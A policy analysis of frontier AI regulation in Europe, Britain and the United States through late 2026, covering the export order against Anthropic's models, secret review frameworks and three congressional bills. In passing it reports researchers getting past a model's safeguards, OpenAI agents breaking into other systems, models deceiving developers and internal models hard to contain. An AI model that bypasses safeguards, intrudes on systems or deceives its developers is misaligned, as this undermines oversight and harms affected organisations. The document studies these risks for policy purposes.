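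*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps per quarter fell by half. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so some of those that never appeared would probably have been popular. The law applied to any app with European users, wherever its maker was, which left few unaffected apps for comparison. The result therefore depends heavily on timing, and other changes in the store around 2018 could explain part of it.

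A third study comes closer to AI because it measures the use of computing power. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud provider. European firms cut their data storage by 26 per cent and their computation by 15 per cent relative to similar American firms. These cuts are what one would expect if the law had made data 20 per cent more expensive. But the law was partly meant to make firms store less personal data, so not all of this is a loss.

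Together these studies are strong evidence that the GDPR had some economic cost. But they are better evidence about the AI Act's high-risk rules than about its systemic-risk duties for frontier models. The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, including start-ups with a few employees, and the high-risk rules will also affect many small companies. The systemic-risk duties apply to only a handful of developers. If those duties cost a developer €10 million a year, an amount that could ruin a small app company, the expense would still be small compared with the cost of building a leading model.

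Delay could matter more than money at the frontier, but none of the three studies measures it. In one case under the GDPR, Meta put off launching its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024 after the Irish data regulator objected to its plans for training on users' posts. Europeans waited about nine months for a limited version, which arrived in March 2025. Meta continued its research and its sales elsewhere, so the delay did little to reduce America's research lead.

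### Capital, electricity and chips

Europe also lacks much of what it takes to build frontier models. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European ones. *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), written for the Commission by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, found that funds in the EU raised only 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, against 52 per cent in the United States. It also found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones.

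Computing power is just as unevenly spread. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 500 large AI computing systems. The United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries.

The order of events also makes the AI Act an unlikely cause of the gap. Europe was already far behind when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, well over a year before the Act became law. Britain has no AI Act, yet private investment in AI there was $4.5 billion in 2024, about a twenty-fourth of the American figure, according to the Stanford report. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain's data protection law is a close copy of the GDPR and its economy is much smaller than America's.

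Regulation can reduce investment, since investors avoid places where they expect expensive rules. Draghi also blamed regulation, and counted about 100 EU laws on technology. But repealing the AI Act would not give Europe more chips or cheaper electricity. Regulation probably explains some of Europe's weakness in start-ups and consumer products, but much less of its absence from the frontier.

Adopting the same rules could put more at risk in the United States than in Europe, which had little frontier research to lose. An American rule that delayed training or release would affect the companies that hold the lead. But the main American developers already follow the European safety chapter, so an American law with similar content should add little to their work.

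### Britain's access without a law

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, when leading developers agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park that governments should help test new models. The institute has no power to demand a model or stop its release. London is home to Google DeepMind, although an American company owns it.

Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test models before release. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had together tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Companies have a reason to cooperate, since they can fix the weaknesses that the testers find.

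The Commission can compel a company to give it access to a model but has few people to examine it. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and can examine models well, but it depends on companies granting access voluntarily, and an American company that disliked its findings could withdraw it.

Access also depends on the American government. In June 2026 it barred everyone except American citizens from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act. Countries behind the frontier can make rules only for the models they are allowed to buy.

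In September a parliamentary joint committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI law with stronger independent oversight. In its November reply, the government stressed the role of existing regulators, and it has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on common principles first.

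### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham began presenting the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he set out plans for a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four aims:

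- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These principles are not yet specific enough for a company to test itself against. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards will be hard to write. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

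Politics may be harder still, because in early September all the G20 members backed an American-led preference for using existing regulators over creating new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Britain's approach could fit that preference, because the institute tests models without regulating anyone. A compact that let independent experts examine models but gave no one the power to block them would be easier for Washington to accept. It would also let the developer decide on each release, as Britain's arrangement does now.

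Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but concedes that governments may need to introduce safeguards sooner. The summit is almost a year away, which is longer than Finke's estimate of America's lead over China. If that estimate is right and the gap holds, Chinese developers will by then have better models than today's best American ones. An agreement would therefore need China as well as the United States, and the G20 includes both.

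## Washington in the summer of 2026: release control without a written standard

In June 2026 the American government forced a model off the market three days after launch and persuaded a second company to hold back its next model. It had no law on frontier models and no published standard for judging whether a model was safe. Britain's government can test a frontier model but cannot stop its release.

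President Trump had promised to deregulate. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety testing. In late 2025 a leaked draft of another order still called AI's catastrophic risks a "purely speculative suspicion", according to Hyperdimensional.

### From Mythos Preview to the June order

The change began in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model was so good at finding software flaws. The limited release let partners repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. This head start for defenders is the main security argument for the government's later restrictions.

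In May leading American companies agreed to submit new models to CAISI before release. *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or what it would do if a model tested badly.

Meanwhile the White House was drafting an executive order. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's briefing, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", PBS reported. On 2 June he signed a version that allowed 30 days.

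The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary programme for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The programme has three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
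2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. But a developer can finish its own tests during those 30 days, so the review need not delay the release by its full length.

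The order also says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gives the main role to the Treasury and the security agencies, and only provides for consulting CAISI's parent agency through the Commerce Department. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

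### Who lost access to Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model with different safeguards. Mythos had fewer and went only to a few partners for cyber defence. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict both.

The government's order barred only foreign nationals from using Fable, but everyone lost access, so accounts differ on whom the government shut out. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it switched off both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality immediately.

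The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for an export that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never used one to cover all foreigners everywhere.

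On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

### How strong the security reasons were

The government had a serious reason to worry. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and Amazon researchers had then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety points out that if users could easily get past them, Fable might be nearly as dangerous as Mythos. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic fixed the problem.

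The evidence about Amazon's technique is much weaker. The technique got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Attackers would therefore have gained little from the technique, and barring foreigners from Fable could not stop attackers from using Kimi.

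Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which badly wanted its model back and did not mention the exploit code in its first statement. But Anthropic named the models it had tested, while the government released no evidence. The order also hurt defenders, because Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

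Anthropic had also worked with American and British government testers before launch, so cooperation had not protected it from the order. Neither side had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
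- how little effort an attack then takes
- how easily other people can find the technique

Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. If officials had used such a scale in June, they would have had to compare Fable with older models before acting.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. According to OpenAI, the government asked it to begin with a small group of partners, and it did so and told officials who they were. The company objected to making restricted access the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. It agreed because it thought cooperation was the best route to a wider release within weeks (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch, which OpenAI scheduled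 for the next day (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

| Model | What happened | Who decided | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected partners only | Anthropic | From April, with no general release |
| Mythos 5 | Closed to all users | Anthropic, to comply with the government's order | 14 days for some American organisations, longer for other partners |
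| Fable 5 | Closed to all users | Anthropic, to comply with the government's order | About 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Selected partners only | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |

The administration finished its review framework by the 1 August deadline and discussed it with leading companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Although the tests and thresholds are classified, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is not. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

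Some secrecy makes sense, because developers who knew the exact tests could train their models to pass them, and a detailed test of hacking ability might help attackers. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the subjects, the pass mark and the deadline for a decision.

The framework also leaves out open-weight models. If an American company planned to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, reviewing it before release would be more useful than reviewing a closed model, because nobody could recall the weights later.

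In August only the companies taking part could see the details of the review framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these are mostly large companies. A smaller company can't easily prepare for a test it knows nothing about, or tell investors when it will be able to sell its model. The secrecy probably does favour large companies, although the only two companies the government is known to have held back that summer were among the largest.

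### How a voluntary programme can work as a licence

A voluntary programme works like a licence if a company expects to lose more by refusing than by taking part. The government had shown with Anthropic that it could close a model without warning, using a law unrelated to the programme. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, and it agreed without the government needing to threaten it.

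The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes this argument from the left. The International Center for Law & Economics generally favours light regulation. On the day Trump signed the order, one of its scholars praised the order for keeping the review voluntary but warned that the review could become a hidden approval system (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026). After Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

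Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the arrangement "soft compliance". In her view, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what criteria it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports Ji's comments and the senators' questions, and adds that the White House had put no single official in charge.

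An ordinary licence has published requirements, and usually a deadline and a right of appeal. In June 2026 developers risked being refused without any of these protections. However, OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and it may have cooperated partly to influence the framework.

### Why officials might always say no

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who writes Hyperdimensional, argued in late June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model as capable as Mythos approved. The government was holding back both Fable and GPT-5.6 at the time. He expected officials to answer "no" every time until they had a standard that reassured them. Presumably, an official who approves a model takes the blame if someone uses it in an attack, while the losses from a refusal fall on other people.

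Ball agreed that the dangers were real but doubted that the government could write a good standard soon, partly because it had so few experts. It had hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, then dismissed him within days. Ball also thought that a standard written in June might be out of date by September, which is a problem for any detailed standard.

The government approved both models within two weeks of Ball's essay, before it had finished its framework, so his prediction of "no" was too strong. Officials were under pressure to approve them, since Trump wanted to protect the American lead and his adviser David Sacks had said publicly that he hoped Fable would return. Still, Ball was right that companies could not tell what would satisfy the government or how long they would have to wait.

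Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had a direct interest in faster approval, so his claims about cost deserve careful checking. But the Center for American Progress, which has no such interest, also criticised the lack of public rules.

### What a delay of a few weeks costs

A delay is expensive because, as Ball points out, developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. He does not say exactly how long this period lasts, so the table shows how much of it a delay would take up if the period were three, four or six months long.

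| Delay | Share of 3 months | Share of 4 months | Share of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6) | 14% | 11% | 7% |
| 19 days (Fable 5) | 21% | 16% | 10% |
| 30 days (first review period in the signed order) | 33% | 25% | 16% |
| 90 days (maximum in the May draft) | 99% | 74% | 49% |

If a model would earn $2 billion, spread evenly over four months, a 19-day delay would cost its developer about $310 million. The 90 days in the May draft would cost nearly $1.5 billion, which helps explain why some companies wanted 14 days.

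These figures assume that the period ends on the same date even if the release is late, which is realistic if a competitor's next model ends it. If the government delays every leading company equally, each model stays at the frontier longer, so the loss is smaller. Customers may also keep paying for a developer's older models during the delay, which would reduce the loss further. But the loss is larger if sales are highest just after release.

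These controls can slow research only indirectly, by reducing the sales that help pay for the next model. Ball warns that companies are building $100 billion data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. A delay of two or three weeks would not make investors stop paying for those data centres, but they might stop if the government let only about a hundred companies use each new model, and America could then lose part of its advantage in computing power.

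Ball also argues that developers need large numbers of real users to improve their safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable blocked many harmless requests, and ordinary use would show Anthropic which of those requests it could safely allow. Preventing a wide release therefore harms safety as well as sales, although a limited release provides some of the same information.

The ban on foreign employees is a more direct threat to research. Anthropic uses its newest models heavily in its own work, so a long order like this could slow its researchers even if it kept selling older models. This order lasted only 18 days, whereas Anthropic's own decision to delay pretraining in November set it back at least six weeks.

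### What the Pentagon's dispute shows about discretion

When officials can stop a model without a written standard, a company has to trust their motives, and Anthropic had reason not to. It had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Just Security, this led some people to suspect that the June order was also aimed at Anthropic.

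The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's actions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, an argument that could apply to almost any developer. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

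The dispute does not prove that the June order was retaliation. Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act, and the government also held back GPT-5.6, even though it was on better terms with OpenAI. But the government made a request to OpenAI before launch and issued an order to Anthropic after launch. Because the order and its reasons are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence, the timing or the dispute explains the difference.

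The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It worries more about the power itself, which a president could use, for example, to secretly hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The Center does not claim this has happened.

The designation cases also suggest that ordinary lawsuits are too slow to protect a company from a wrongful delay. The August and September rulings came about six and seven months after the designation, by which time a new model could have lost most of its commercial advantage. A judge can sometimes suspend an order sooner, but an order is hard to challenge when the government has not explained its reasons. The Center wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory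 disclosure and court review. Several bills would now put government approval or a power to block models into law.

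## Bills in Congress for a regulator that can block a model

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, and all three would let the government block a dangerous model. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House had written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models. The proposals differ mainly in whether a developer needs permission to release a model or can release it unless the government finds a reason to stop the release.

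### The licensing idea of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke those licences. Markus Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea that July in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted experts to write safety standards, developers to register and report to the government, and an authority to enforce the standards, perhaps by licensing the release or even the training of frontier models.

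Critics replied that licences protect established companies such as OpenAI. If the tests and lawyers for an application cost $20 million, a company with annual revenue of $8 billion would spend 0.25 per cent of it, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 10 per cent. This objection is weaker for frontier AI than for most industries, because a newcomer must spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it has anything to license. A slow or unpredictable decision would probably hurt a small company more than the cost of applying, because the company may have no older model to sell while it waits.

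Open-weight models are harder to control through a licence, because a licence works only if somebody stays responsible for the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. An American licence could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but people could still download a Chinese model with the same abilities some months later. A licence therefore protects people from misuse for about as long as the American lead lasts, unless China adopts a similar rule.

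The political mood soon turned against licensing. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although that bill contained no licence. CSIS describes how the federal government came to oppose even milder state laws for fear they would hold back AI development. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the next change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

### From a three-year override to a federal minimum

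In June 2026 Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how AI models are developed, but not how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks. The draft would also have made CAISI a permanent body, but its job would have been to write voluntary guidelines and standards, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

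Safety advocates thought this was a bad trade. The news site ArcaMax quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI as saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thought state laws already did far more for child safety and consumers. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier safety, but concluded that it was worse than nothing because it overrode state laws.

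On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the parts on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. This version would override fewer state laws. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports, but states could still regulate the use of AI and protect children.

Supporters and critics disagreed about what "new" meant. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, interpreted the clause as covering future state laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described it as displacing existing laws too. The official summary supports both readings because it uses the word "new" but also lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. A court might have had to decide whether those laws survived.

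Some proposals still paired federal regulation with overriding state laws in the autumn. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's leaked draft in October also overrode state laws. But when the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November, Representative Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Trahan's revised bill and the MONITOR Act also leave stronger state laws in place.

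This change better protects the public if the federal rules prove weak. It also removes one of the industry's main reasons to support a federal law, because companies would have to follow any stricter state rules as well as the federal ones. California could then set rules for the whole country, much as Europe's market can influence American developers. A strong federal law might still reduce the number of state laws by giving state legislators less reason to write them.

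### FRONTIER: release unless the government objects

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the most detail on how a power to block models could work. Trahan's revision no longer overrides state laws, but it still relies on private evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the state laws do, and sorts developers into three tiers.

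| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the previous three years | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed evaluator to assess continuously whether the safety work is adequate |

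The tiers partly address the complaint about small companies and narrow the gap that the state laws leave for laboratories with little revenue. A gap remains at the top, because a company that spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $2 billion would not need a licensed evaluator.

The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them. It could therefore exempt models that had fallen behind the frontier, but Congress would have to pass a new law to cover a small model that better algorithms had made dangerous.

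The regulator would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, while the private evaluators would propose their own tests when they applied for a licence. The evaluators would judge whether a company's precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose an evaluator expected $20 billion in benefits from a model and saw a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm would be $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. Many people would not accept that risk, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of such a disaster.

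A developer would not need approval before release. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out what happens if an evaluator decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk:

1. The evaluator tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that restricts the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
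3. The Secretary can issue a final order for up to 90 days after making a written finding, and can renew it only with a fresh finding.
4. The company can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and then go to court.

Every order would have to state the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it. A company that disobeyed could have to pay up to $10 million per violation per day. The July text also made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the law had been in force that June, the Commerce Department could not have used an unpublished export order against Fable for that reason, though it might have given a different reason.

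The bill also closes a gap in California's law, which did not cover the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if it injured no one. The June draft had already dropped the requirement of actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text includes them.

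The FRONTIER Act would depend heavily on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates this office in a single line of its definitions. NIH took sixteen months to write its recombinant DNA guidelines, even though it already had a grant system and scientific staff.

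### MONITOR and SAFE AI: permission and standards

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs government approval before releasing an advanced model. They think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. Private evaluators would examine the models, as under FRONTIER.

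If officials were too busy or too nervous to decide, a developer could release its model under FRONTIER but not under MONITOR. Dean Ball's worry that officials find it safest to keep refusing therefore applies much more to MONITOR. But under FRONTIER, an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through because nobody had studied it in time.

The SAFE AI Act comes from Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would require adequate safety practices, a requirement that Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing from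 existing law.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed, or around the end of 2028 if Congress passed it in mid-2027. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in under three months, so developers could release many models before then. But the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, so for more than a year the government might again be able to stop a model without a finished standard for judging it, although the sponsors promise companies due process.

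| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the model | Private evaluators | Private evaluators | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Before release | No approval needed, but the government can block a dangerous model | The developer needs approval | The model must meet federal standards, and the government can block it |
| Internal use | The July text lets an emergency order stop it | The approval requirement concerns release | Evaluators test the model first |
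| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

### One model under all three bills

Suppose a very large American company finishes training a model on 1 March. Its researchers want to use the model at once, and the company plans to release it on 1 May.

Under FRONTIER, the researchers start on 1 March and the release goes ahead on 1 May unless someone finds a serious danger. Suppose the company's evaluator discovers on 10 March that the model could soon help amateurs make a biological weapon. It must tell the Secretary by 13 March. If the Secretary issues a provisional order on 15 March, using the July procedure, the order can last until 29 April. A final order could then hold the model back until 28 July, 88 days after the planned release, though the company could end the order sooner by fixing the problem. If the evaluator considered the danger serious but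 not imminent, the emergency power would not apply and the company could still release the model on 1 May.

Under MONITOR, the researchers also start on 1 March. If approval takes 60 days and the company applies on 1 April, the release is delayed until 31 May. If it applies as soon as training ends, it has an answer by 30 April and loses no time. The company could not release a dangerous model until it had satisfied the regulator, even if nobody called the danger imminent.

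Under SAFE AI, government evaluators test the model before the researchers use it. If the tests take three weeks, the researchers start on 22 March, but the release can still go ahead on 1 May. The evaluators have a chance to find the weapons problem before staff across the company use the model.

So a similar amount of testing mostly puts sales at risk under MONITOR but can delay research directly under SAFE AI. Three weeks is about a tenth of the American lead, which Finke estimates at seven months. A company that trained three such models in a year could lose up to nine weeks. The real loss would probably be much smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model and evaluators inside the company could start testing before training ended.

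If the company in this example wants to publish the model's weights, the July FRONTIER text treats that as a substantial change and requires a new risk assessment, but not approval. An emergency order issued after publication would come too late, so MONITOR's approval requirement would protect people better in this case.

### Private evaluators or government testers

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private evaluators, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Capitol Releases quotes him calling for a competitive market of evaluators who are accountable for real-world results. Under the July FRONTIER text, an evaluator would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

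This gives evaluators a reason to be strict, but their mistakes may come to light too rarely. If a lax evaluator had a 2 per cent chance each year of missing something that later caused visible harm, it would have a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after five years. The developer also chooses and pays its evaluator, and may prefer a lenient one. The bill therefore requires evaluators to prove that they are independent of the industry, and Congress's auditors would report on the market every year.

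The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented on an earlier blueprint that also relied on a new industry of private assessors. It argued that because there are only about five frontier companies, the government could test models itself, perhaps faster and more independently. This argument supports the SAFE AI approach. But the institute also warned that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The European Commission already has this problem.

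Lawsuits could help where regulators miss something. SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If such a rule had been in force in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face could have sought damages from OpenAI for the break-in. Trahan has a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The threat of damages applies at every stage of development and needs no inspector, but it works poorly for the largest disasters because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

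### Models that stay inside the company

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

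A licence for release does not cover models that a company does not release. It might even encourage secrecy, because a company that expected a refusal could decide not to apply. Withholding the model would make the public safer from misuse, but the model could still escape control or help to build a more dangerous successor.

SAFE AI deals with this problem most directly because it requires tests before internal deployment. But OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during training and security tests, so even a check before internal deployment could come too late. Evaluators inside the company might notice such behaviour earlier if they were allowed to watch training.

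The July FRONTIER bill lets the Secretary stop internal use and even development of a model, and it requires large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal models. But the Secretary still needs to hear about a danger in time, and even OpenAI was slow to understand break-ins by its own agents. Staff could also warn the Secretary, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the July bill did not protect whistleblowers.

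Two narrower bills also concern internal models. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsor the bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). A similar shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047 was controversial only two years earlier.

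### Competitiveness and support

Obernolte presented the July FRONTIER Act as a way to keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that the bill focuses on a handful of companies. Its tiers, time limits on orders and protection of trade secrets all limit the burden it places on companies. The Alliance for a Better Future, an advocacy group, praised the bill for protecting Americans while preserving the country's lead.

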